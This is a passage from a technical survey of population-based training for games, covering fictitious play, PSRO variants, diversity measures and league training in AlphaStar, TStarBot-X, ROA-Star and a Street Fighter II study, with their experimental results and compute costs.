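Under the uniform rule, each new agent trains against a randomly chosen past version. This is fictitious play with trained agents as the strategies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play, the average of each player's past choices converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The guarantee applies to the average, not the newest agent, so the developer has to keep the old versions and play a mixture of them. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich and colleagues extended fictitious play to games with many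 moves, as fictitious self-play.

Convergence can be slow even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first agent plays rock, each later one is the best response to the average so far, and ties go to the choice already in use. The population then adds three papers, six scissors, nine rocks and twelve papers:

| Agents so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response's score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
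| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

Each run is longer than the last because there is a longer history to outweigh. Once the population is large, halving the value in the last column takes four times as many agents. Repeats have to count in the average. If each distinct strategy counted only once, training would get stuck at rock and paper, because the best response to an even mixture of those two is paper, which is already in the population.

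In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game, with exploitability falling in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Robinson's proof gives a much weaker guarantee, under which halving the exploitability in a game with ten strategies per player could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example depends on an adversary who breaks every tie in the worst way. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved that fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule achieves Karlin's rate in one class of games.

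Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a game with ten strategies per player in which ties occur only at the first step and halving takes at least about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) describes this game as three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily small in other games. These games were designed as worst cases, but they show that linking a few simple cycles can make the uniform rule very slow. It is slow partly because the average moves in whole steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that a continuous-time version, in which the average moves smoothly, converges in proportion to 1/t.

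The uniform rule loses no training signal in an additive game, where all opponents are equally informative, but it wastes effort on weak opponents in a monotonic game. Suppose a population has 20 versions, each 100 Elo points above the one before. If the learner starts as a copy of the newest version, a randomly chosen opponent gives on average a fifth of the signal that the newest version gives. The uniform rule can also be slow in a cycle. With the win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, a population that starts from the third player adds the second player three or four times before it adds the first. Muller and colleagues saw the same kind of waste in Kuhn poker, where the uniform rule approached equilibrium more slowly than the Nash rule.

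### The Nash mixture

Under the Nash rule, each new agent trains against an equilibrium of the current payoff matrix. If training always finds an exact best response, this is the double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003. In an additive or monotonic game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent so far, so the rule amounts to self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an even mixture of the three agents, which solves the game.

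Double oracle reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. If the best response to the Nash mixture is already in the population, it can't beat the mixture, so no other strategy in the game can either, and the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise double oracle adds the best response to the population, and it will eventually run out of strategies to add. In the worst case, it adds every strategy in the game.

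*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result that explains why the rule usually does better than this but can still add unhelpful strategies. If the population lacks some member of the full game's equilibrium, at least one missing member ties with or beats the current Nash mixture. Adding that member would be useful, but the best response is often a different strategy that exploits the current mixture more heavily and is no use later. In the paper's experiments on random payoff matrices, the Nash rule still did better than adding strategies at random.

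The Nash rule takes a lot of computation, both to play the games and to train the agents. Each new agent has to play every existing one, so at 1,000 games per pair, a population of 50 needs about 1.2 million games just for the matrix. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the need for these games. Each agent also needs a full training run, and the next run can't start until the previous one ends.

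McAleer and colleagues address the second problem by training several agents at once. The lowest agent trains against the Nash mixture of the finished agents, as in ordinary PSRO. The next trains against a mixture that also includes the current version of the lowest agent, and so on. When the lowest agent stops improving, the method freezes it, and the next one is already partly trained. Only the lowest agent can join the finished set, so the guarantee still holds. With three agents in training on Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards, this method reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a version in which all three trained against the same mixture. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, it won 71% of games on average against four existing programs.

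### Gamescapes and effective diversity

If a population already contains an equilibrium, the Nash rule adds nothing more to it. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that there may still be a lot to learn. Suppose players of any game could also choose to force a tie. Always forcing a tie is an equilibrium, but a player who does so only ties with a weak opponent, while one who knows the game's other strategies and counter-strategies can win heavily.

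They therefore aim instead to enlarge what they call the gamescape. Each row of the payoff matrix lists one agent's results against the population, and the results of a mixture of agents are a weighted average of their rows. The gamescape is the set of all these averages, which is the convex hull of the rows. For an additive table it is a line segment, and for rock-paper-scissors it is a triangle. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the triangle's shape, because it repeats an existing corner.

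If population Q can play every mixture that population P can play, Q does at least as well as P against any third population, since it can copy P. Adding an agent that beats the Nash mixture always enlarges the gamescape, because an agent whose results matched those of some mixture of existing agents could at best tie with the Nash mixture.

Balduzzi and colleagues also define effective diversity, which measures how heavily the best agents beat one another:

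d = Σ p(i) p(j) max(A(i, j), 0),

where p is the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium and the sum covers every ordered pair. Agents outside the equilibrium don't count, so a population gains nothing from members that lose in unusual ways. If one agent beats all the others, the effective diversity is zero. For rock-paper-scissors with margins of 1, it is 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. For the three Go programs from earlier, the value version's win over the policy version contributes 0.625 × 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.016. The other two wins contribute the same amount, for a total of 0.047.

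### Training on strengths

The rectified Nash rule is meant to increase effective diversity. It has four steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix.
2. For each agent with positive weight, keep the weights of the agents it beats or ties and set the rest to zero.
3. Train a copy of the agent against this reduced mixture.
4. Add all the new agents to the population.

In an additive or monotonic game, the best agent has all the weight, so the rule again amounts to self-play. In a cyclic game, each agent gets better at beating the opponents it already beats and doesn't train against the ones it loses to.

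The disc game shows the reason for this. Rock is at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, each 0.5 from the centre. The score of (a, b) against (c, d) is ad − bc, so (a, b) improves fastest by moving in the direction (d, −c), which is the opponent's direction turned 90 degrees clockwise. If rock trains against scissors, it moves at 30 degrees, mostly outwards. If it trains against paper, it moves at 150 degrees, straight towards scissors, which beats paper. The table shows what happens if all three agents take a step of 0.1 under the same rule.

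| Each agent trains against | Distance from the centre afterwards | Margin of each win |
|---|---|---|
| The agent it beats | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The agent it loses to | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The Nash mixture | 0.50 (no change) | 0.22 (no change) |

Training on strengths therefore expands the triangle, while training on weaknesses shrinks it. Training against the Nash mixture stalls, because the mixture is equivalent to an agent at the centre of the disc. Every agent scores zero against it, so no change to an agent improves its score. The same happens for any population whose triangle contains the centre, however small the triangle is.

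The gamescape shrinks only if the new agents replace the old ones. PSRO keeps the old ones. The agents that trained on their weaknesses then lie on the sides of the original triangle, so the gamescape doesn't change and the developer has wasted three training runs.

It is less clear that expanding the triangle is worth the effort. Both the small triangle and the large one contain the equilibrium, so neither population beats the other when both play their best mixtures. The larger one does better only against an opponent that plays badly. For example, its version of paper beats an opponent that always plays rock by a wider margin. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also produce many narrow specialists if every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares.

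### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues compared four of the rules, all but the fixed opponent, on two games with strong cycles. In their version of Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas, and the player who wins more areas wins. In differentiable Lotto, each player places several servers on a plane and divides one unit of mass among them. Nine customers split themselves among both players' servers, favoring nearby ones. Each server's share of customers is weighted by its mass, and the player with the larger total wins. The payoffs change smoothly as the servers move, so Lotto agents can learn by gradient ascent. The Blotto agents used reinforcement learning.

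The researchers gave every rule the same number of calls to the training method and compared the resulting populations by relative population performance, in which each side plays its best mixture. The rectified rule beat all the others over a wide range of numbers of calls. The uniform and Nash rules were about equal, and self-play was the worst. In Lotto, the rectified rule was also the only one that enlarged the gamescape in every round.

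Self-play was at a disadvantage because it entered only its final agent, while the other rules entered whole populations. When the researchers kept all the agents that self-play had produced, it still did worst in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, to their surprise, it did slightly better than both the uniform and the Nash rules. This may be because a learner that goes round a cycle produces agents from all parts of it, and the best mixture of these agents can be strong even if the newest is weak. If so, much of the benefit of a population method in such a game comes from saving the old agents, and the choice of training opponents matters less.

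The budgets didn't include the games needed for the payoff matrices. This favours the rectified rule over self-play, which doesn't need a matrix during training. Relative population performance also compares the populations only with each other, so a population could win every comparison and still lose badly to a strategy that none of the four rules had found.

### When training on strengths gets stuck

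McAleer and colleagues found a small game in which this happens. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, a champion, that beats each of the others by 0.4. The champion is the only equilibrium. These are the results for the five rules if training starts from rock with an exact oracle:

| Rule | Agents in order | Finds the champion? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed opponent (rock)** | Rock, paper, paper, paper... | No |
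| **Latest copy** | Rock, paper, scissors, rock... | No |
| **Uniform** | Rock, paper, paper, champion | Yes |
| **Nash** | Rock, paper, scissors, champion | Yes |
| **Rectified Nash** | Rock, paper, scissors, then stops | No |

Once the population trained under the rectified rule contains rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors, the two agents it ties or beats. Rock scores 0.5 against this mixture and the champion scores 0.4, so the best response is rock. Likewise, paper and scissors are the best responses to the mixtures they train against, so training ends with a population in which every mixture loses to the champion.

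Balduzzi and colleagues' pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It adds up the new agent's wins over the whole Nash mixture and counts its losses as zero. The champion would then score 0.4 and rock, paper and scissors only 0.33 each, so an exact oracle would find the champion. But if the champion beat the others by only 0.3, this version would also stop early. The difference between the two versions matters less for a neural network that changes in small steps, because its current wins mostly remain wins.

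Muller and colleagues had already seen the rectified rule stall in Kuhn poker, where it kept returning to the same policies. They pointed out that the rule was designed for symmetric games, whereas the two players in Kuhn poker have different roles. That explanation doesn't apply to McAleer and colleagues' game, or to their tests on symmetric games with random payoffs. A random game with 60 strategies is about 97% cyclic on average, so it should suit a method designed for cycles. Yet the rectified rule rarely came close to equilibrium in these tests, while McAleer and colleagues' own version of the Nash rule came close every time.

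The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measure different things. The rectified rule produced populations that did well against those produced by competing rules in Blotto and Lotto, but it is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium and often doesn't.

### Later measures of diversity

Later researchers mostly kept the Nash rule and added a diversity bonus to the new agent's training objective. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) uses expected cardinality, the average size of a random subset of the population drawn by a process that tends not to pick similar agents together. Near-copies therefore add little to this average. Other measures from the same period reward behaviour that differs from the existing agents' or results that lie outside the current gamescape. Hu, Li and colleagues object in *A-PSRO* (2023) that none of these bonuses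 guarantees a new agent will bring the population closer to equilibrium.

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) goes further and proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better approximation to equilibrium. In the game with the champion, for example, the champion alone can't be beaten, even though its gamescape is a single point. The gamescape of rock, paper and scissors is a triangle, but every mixture of them loses to the champion by 0.4.

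The 2023 paper therefore measures a population by its population exploitability, which is the most any strategy in the full game can win against the population's safest mixture. This is 0 for the champion alone and 0.4 for rock, paper and scissors. The paper's algorithm, PSD-PSRO, rewards agents that play differently from every mixture of the existing ones. Enlarging the set of available mixtures never increases population exploitability, but it may not reduce it.

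Hu and colleagues drop diversity as the main goal. They look for the strategy that, when given a small share of the current Nash mixture, most improves the mixture's result against its best response. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a strategy that improves this result exists unless the mixture is already an equilibrium of the full game, so with exact calculation every round can make progress. But the method must calculate best responses over the full list of strategies, which is easy for a game written as a payoff table and very hard for a game like StarCraft.

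*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem extends beyond the rectified rule. For any rule that calculates a single training mixture from the population's own payoff matrix, as the uniform and Nash rules do, and for any number of strategies N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least N − 1 rounds. The game's designer can work out in advance which mixture the rule will choose and include a useless strategy that beats that mixture by more than the useful ones do. Other mixtures of the same agents could lead to an equilibrium much sooner, in at most three rounds if the equilibrium is a single strategy.

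For example, suppose the population in the game with the champion is rock and paper. The Nash mixture is all paper, and the best response to it is scissors. But if rock has between 30% and 40% of the weight, the best response is the champion. A random mixture of rock and paper has a 10% chance of falling in this range, so ten random mixtures have a 65% chance of including at least one that does.

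Global PSRO, by Zhang and colleagues, follows this idea. In each round, it trains responses to the Nash mixture (or another standard choice) and to several random mixtures, estimates the population exploitability after adding each response, and keeps the best one. It also keeps the opponent it trained to test the enlarged population. To save time, a single neural network represents all the candidates and takes the mixture as an input.

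The comparison used a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards simultaneously for prizes. All the methods had the same number of training steps. NeuPL, an earlier method, uses one network to represent the whole population.

| Method | Population exploitability, 19 million steps | Population exploitability, 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| **PSRO, Nash** | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| **PSRO, uniform** | 0.50 | 0.23 |
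| **PSD-PSRO, Nash** | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| **PSD-PSRO, uniform** | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| **NeuPL, Nash** | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| **Global PSRO** | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The diversity bonus made little difference to the final result under the Nash rule, but it seems to have helped under the uniform rule. Sharing a network helped a lot early on, presumably because new agents didn't have to relearn the basics. Global PSRO did best. It did much worse when its candidates were chosen at random, so selecting them by population exploitability is important.

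The figures are estimates from four runs and contain errors. True population exploitability can't rise when a population grows, but the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 partway through training, and the estimate for the uniform rule rose from 0.20 to 0.25. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, but Global PSRO's final lead is larger than that. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the plain Nash rule did about as well as Global PSRO and sometimes slightly better.

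### Matching the rule to the game

If the payoff matrix is close to additive, or monotonic with few loops of wins among the strong agents, training against the latest copy is the best choice because it gives the strongest training signal and needs no matrix. Saving old versions and occasionally playing the newest agent against them is still useful, because a falling win rate is an early warning of cycles or forgetting. A large cyclic share alone isn't enough reason to switch to other opponents, since uneven margins can produce one even in a game with a consistent order.

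If agents really do beat each other in cycles, the choice between the uniform and Nash rules depends mainly on how much time and compute training and evaluation take. The uniform rule suits a developer who trains one agent continuously and can't play every pair, though it may need many more versions. Giving more weight to opponents that are hard to beat, as AlphaStar's developers did with prioritized fictitious self-play, reduces the time wasted on weak ones. The Nash rule makes better use of each training run, so it suits games in which training takes a lot of compute and evaluation takes little. If the cycles are among middling agents, a developer can use the Nash rule there and return to training against the latest copy once one agent beats all the others, a change the Nash rule makes automatically.

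The rectified rule is useful if the population already contains a good approximation to equilibrium and the aim is to win by more against flawed opponents. It shouldn't be the only rule, because it can stop before it finds an equilibrium. Adding agents from the Nash rule in every round would avoid this, and in the game with the champion one such agent is enough.

A payoff matrix describes only the agents that a developer has already found. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest training against random mixtures of opponents to discover the missing ones, and Zhang and colleagues' results support this. So even when the matrix clearly favours one rule, it makes sense to use part of the training budget on responses to mixtures that the rule wouldn't choose.

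## Running a league: AlphaStar and its successors

A league trains several agents at once in different roles. The main agents train to beat everybody, while the exploiters train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In PSRO, by contrast, every new agent trains to score as highly as possible against a mixture of existing ones. DeepMind introduced league training for AlphaStar after finding that even fictitious self-play didn't produce strong StarCraft II agents. The company compares exploiters to a human player's practice partners, who can expose that player's flaws without being able to beat everyone else.

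### The three roles

In StarCraft II, each side plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of 12 agents at the same time, four for each race. Each agent began as a copy of one that imitated human play. At intervals, a frozen copy of each agent, called a player, was added to the league as a possible opponent.

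| Role | Agents in training | Opponents | When the league freezes a copy | Reset to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% players that cause it trouble | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **Main exploiter** | 3 | Current main agents, or sometimes their past versions if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
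| **League exploiter** | 6 | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After each copy with a probability of 25% |

The 35% of games that are self-play cover all three races, so the latest Protoss agent also plays the latest Terran and Zerg agents. The 15% are against past main exploiters and forgotten players, which are earlier main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no such players, these games are self-play too.

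A main exploiter that has just been reset loses almost every game to the current main agents, so it learns little from them. While its win rate against them is below 20%, it plays half of its games against past versions of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level. Once the league has frozen a copy of the exploiter, the reset erases what it learned, and the next attempt may find a different weakness.

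League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so these strategies may still be easy to beat.

Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion took about 22. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to get from imitating humans to beating agents that had been training for weeks.

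### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) picks past opponents according to the learner's win rate, which saves the games that fictitious self-play would waste on weak ones. If x(B) is the learner's win rate against player B, the probability of choosing B is

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum covers all the candidates C. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of f. The default is (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. As p approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary fictitious self-play. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters use it, and so do main agents that are struggling.

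With four past players, the rules divide the games like this:

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 13% | 4% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 56% | 74% | 18% |

The difference is greatest when a large league contains a single strong exploiter. Suppose a main agent beats 99 players 95% of the time but beats the hundredth, a new exploiter, only 10% of the time. Learning a defence would raise its win rate against the exploiter to 50% but lower its win rate against each of the others by one percentage point. Under the uniform rule, the defence isn't worth learning, because it lowers the average win rate from 94.2% to 93.6%. Under the (1 − x)² weighting, the exploiter gets 77% of the games, so the defence is well worth learning. Once the agent has learned it, the exploiter's share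 falls to about 41%, and it falls to 10% if the agent's win rate against the exploiter reaches 80%.

PFSP needs only the learner's results, whereas the Nash rule also needs the results of games between the opponents. But PFSP counts copies separately, so ten near-copies of one exploiter together get ten times the weight of one, which can't happen under the Nash rule. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium, but Vinyals and colleagues don't prove that PFSP does.

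### Human data and the statistic z

Exploiters can't help much if reinforcement learning never discovers a strategy. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds air units and uses them badly, it loses more games, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Training therefore moves it away from air units before it can discover how good they are. DeepMind points out that this problem gets worse over time, because a strategy looks weaker and weaker once an agent stops practising it.

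AlphaStar's developers dealt with this by using human games throughout training. They first trained an imitation agent for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. During reinforcement learning, they penalized agents whose action probabilities differed from the imitation agent's.

The main agents also practised strategies taken from particular human games. A statistic called z summarises each game by recording the player's build order, which is the first 20 units and buildings they made, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, the agent was given a randomly chosen z and rewarded for following it. One of these rewards depended on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. In other games,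 the agent received no z and could choose its own strategy. The agents also received no z when they were tested against people.

### What each part contributed

The full run used 32 of Google's TPU chips for each of the 12 agents, took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues then entered the three main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. All three were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest level. The agents trained only by imitation were rated above 84%.

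To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers ran smaller experiments on one map with only Protoss agents. Training lasted 10 billion steps, about 5% of the full run. By default, the experiments used only main agents and split training equally between self-play and PFSP. They rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents, which included early main agents and league exploiters from the full league.

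| League | Elo of the main agent | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo ratings show that exploiters made the main agent better against a varied set of opponents. The gain is smaller than the same number of points would indicate on the usual Elo scale, because the paper's formula for league ratings uses e where the standard formula uses 10. A 284-point lead predicts a win rate of 67% under the paper's formula, compared with 84% under the standard one.

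A relative population performance of 50% here means that neither league has an advantage. A league's best mixture can include its exploiters, so part of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from the exploiters rather than from a stronger main agent. The two measures are therefore useful together.

Neither column shows whether exploiters were the best use of the computation. If each agent had its own 10 billion steps, the leagues with exploiters used much more computation in total, and the researchers don't report how well a main agent would have done if it had been trained alone with that same total.

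The next experiment varied only the main agents' opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play scored 46% because of the forgetting described earlier. PFSP alone prevented the forgetting, but its Elo was almost 250 points lower than self-play's, probably because many of its games were against outdated opponents. The mixture had the benefits of both. Even an agent that forgets nothing can't come close to 100% in the last column, since its most recent saved version is almost as strong as it is.

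Human data made a bigger difference than exploiters. On a scale where a program that never acts has an Elo of 0 and the game's built-in "elite" program has 603, agents trained without human data reached 149. The imitation agent had 936, and reinforcement learning starting from it reached 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised this to 1,400, and adding z raised it to 1,540. To reach the higher ratings, agents therefore had to be kept practising human strategies during training as well as started from human play.

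### Did the league keep improving?

The researchers also tested the full league's main agents against 17 opponents that were never part of the league. Each followed a particular human strategy, such as a cannon rush (building gun turrets near the enemy's base early in the game) or an early attack by flying units. The main agents kept improving against these opponents as training went on.

That is better evidence than a rising rating within the league, but it doesn't mean the strategies stopped working. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that in AlphaStar's published games, Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush. The held-out test checked whether one side won more than 80 of 160 games, so an agent could pass and still lose often to a given strategy. Players on Battle.net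 may also have carried out the strategy better than the held-out agent did.

Vinyals and colleagues then computed the Nash equilibrium of the league at different times. Most of the weight was on recent players, whereas old players would have kept returning to the equilibrium if training were going round a cycle. For example, player 40, created on day 20, entered the equilibrium immediately, and newer players had completely replaced it five days later. This fits the payoff matrix, in which about 200 three-way cycles involved only main agents and about 3 million involved at least one exploiter. Both results concern only strategies that some player in the league used.

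A third observation, that the main exploiters' ratings fell as training went on, is harder to interpret. Vinyals and colleagues take it as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' time limit stayed the same while the main agents kept training, so the exploiters may have had too little time to catch up. Huang and colleagues, who saw a similar decline when they reproduced AlphaStar's league, also suggest that exploiters that search freely among all strategies find it increasingly hard to counter strong agents.

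### The same recipe with less computation

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried AlphaStar's method on a much smaller scale. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, which played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. AlphaStar's league as a whole generated experience about 73 times faster and trained on it about 30 times faster.

In several runs, the main agent improved but settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with small, cheap units called Zerglings or a push with tougher units called Roaches. The exploiters also used few kinds of units. Training them for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and with fewer steps they couldn't catch up with the main agent. The imitation agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset left an exploiter further behind the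 main agent.

Han and colleagues made four changes:

1. They refined the imitation agent separately on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy. Some exploiters started from these specialised agents.
2. Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter instead of starting again. The league chose one that beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games, preferably close to 50%, so it was slightly weaker than the main agent but still a threat.
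3. Six hand-written rules nudged the main agent towards sensible reactions, such as preparing an answer to flying units after seeing one.
4. After 42 days, they added a penalty for moving too far from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. This reference point improved with the agent, whereas the imitation agent stayed weak.

The final run had one main agent and eight exploiters and lasted 57 days. The main agent beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. It didn't have to move a camera around the map, as AlphaStar's final version did, and the players had only a few games to find its weaknesses.

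In one-week comparisons, the new exploiters built a much wider range of units. They raised the league's relative population performance only slightly, but clearly improved that of the main agents. This suggests that a varied set of exploiters can improve the main agent even if the exploiters are not much stronger. The fourth change raised the relative population performance of both the league and the main agents by more.

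The smaller scale may not be the only reason for the narrow play. Han and colleagues found that in all of AlphaStar's published games against other Zerg players, its Zerg agent built only four kinds of fighting and support units, and it built a few more against the other two races. Zerg against Zerg may reward fewer strategies, or training with all three races may be needed to learn more of them. The small league changed both the scale and the races, so we can't separate these explanations from its results alone.

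### Giving exploiters a target

Huang and colleagues' program, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a human strategy to follow. AlphaStar's exploiters had no such strategy and searched freely for a way to win. Free search works while the main agent has obvious weaknesses, but later exploiters have to find a precise counter to a strong opponent among a very large number of strategies.

ROA-Star keeps 193 different versions of z, chosen from groups of similar human build orders. It records how often the main agent wins with each one and how closely the agent follows it. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

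| Exploiter | Probability | Starting point | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploitative** | 30% | Current main agent | A z among the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| **Explorative** | 50% | Imitation agent | A z among the 15% that the main agent follows least well |
| **Unconditioned** | 20% | Imitation agent | No z, as in AlphaStar |

The exploiter keeps its z until the next reset, so all its training goes into one plan. Exploitative exploiters refine a plan that already works, mostly by controlling units better. Explorative exploiters look for plans the main agent never learned to carry out, perhaps because it stopped trying them early in training.

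With AlphaStar's reward for following the plan z, an explorative exploiter could get most of the reward by building the plan's common units while leaving out the one building that made the plan work. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded correct items in the build order only until the first mistake, and trained the agent directly on the item it had missed. In tests on six plans that the main agent followed poorly, an exploiter trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed any of them. With the new training, the exploiter built the final item in 50% to 80% of the games in which it had completed all the earlier items.

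The ROA-Star team then trained several leagues for five days with the same resources and measured each main agent's lowest win rate against the main agents of the other leagues. It was 6% for the reproduced AlphaStar league, 12% when exploiters followed randomly chosen strategies, and 21% when ROA-Star's method chose those strategies. The full ROA-Star, which also predicts what the opponent is building, reached 50%.

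After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every agent from the two leagues. The reproduced AlphaStar agent had an average win rate of 70%, despite winning only 1% of games against the opponent it did worst against. The comparison doesn't show how the original AlphaStar would have done, because the main agents in both leagues had only about 5% of the original's training steps, and the exploiters in the reproduced league had a tenth of the original time limits. The shorter time limits alone could explain much of the exploiters' trouble keeping up.

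ROA-Star's full run lasted 50 days. Three players ranked between 19th and 39th among the world's Protoss professionals then each played 20 games against the main agent, which won 12, 10 and 10 of them. Its win rate was higher at first and fell as the professionals watched recordings of its games and tried new strategies. The researchers treat the final rates of at least 50% as evidence of robustness, since nobody found a strategy that always won. The decline also shows that, within 20 games, strong players could find and use weaknesses that the exploiter agents had missed.

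### A league for Street Fighter

The three StarCraft programs relied on human games. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested a league without human games in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both sides playing the character Ryu. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. It started from an agent trained against the game's strongest built-in opponent.

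Li and colleagues rated the best agents from each method against one another and the built-in opponent. They then froze the top agents and trained a new exploiter against each until it stopped improving. These are the results for four of the five methods, with the left side of the screen first:

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents training against each other** | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
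| **Fictitious self-play** | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| **PSRO** | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| **League** | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league produced the highest-rated agent, but a new exploiter still beat it 94% of the time. Training two agents against each other took about a fourteenth as many steps as the league and produced agents that were about as easy to exploit. People could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using low kicks at the right moments.

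The league's internal results looked healthy. At one stage, its main exploiter beat all earlier versions of the opposing main agent, as it should, and the newest left-side main agent beat every right-side agent except the newest main agent. A league's internal payoff matrix can therefore look much as its designers intended while the main agent remains easy to beat.

The experiment is not a fair test of AlphaStar's method at full scale, because the league was small and the methods had different numbers of steps. The exploiters' win rates are also too close to 100% to show modest differences between the methods. Still, the experiment shows that adding the three roles isn't enough to make an agent robust, even in a game where one character fights a copy of itself.

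### What a league costs

The three StarCraft II leagues used these resources:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Races and maps** | Three races, four maps | Zerg, one map | Protoss, one map |
| **Agents in training** | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| **Chips** | 384 TPUs | 144 V100 GPUs | 256 V100 GPUs |
| **CPU cores** | 50,400 | 13,440 | 18,400 |
| **Games running at once** | 192,000 | 6,720 | 9,600 |
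| **Days** | 44 | 57 | 50 |
| **Agents saved** | Almost 900 | 583 | 768 |

ROA-Star used about a quarter as many training steps per agent as AlphaStar and about a thirteenth as many for the whole league, though its league had to learn only one race and AlphaStar's had to learn three. Huang and colleagues describe ROA-Star as using orders of magnitude less resources, which is a larger saving than the one in training steps. ROA-Star's run was still expensive. It took about 307,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $307,000 at $1 per GPU-hour, before the cost of the CPUs.

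Exploiters account for most of the computation a league needs. They made up nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents and three of ROA-Star's four, and they used two thirds of TStarBot-X's training GPUs. In their survey of self-play methods, Zhang and colleagues name the extra computation as the drawback of AlphaStar's three roles. *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) also criticizes leagues for the computation they need. Its method, designed for teams of different kinds of agents, trains current agents together with older versions.

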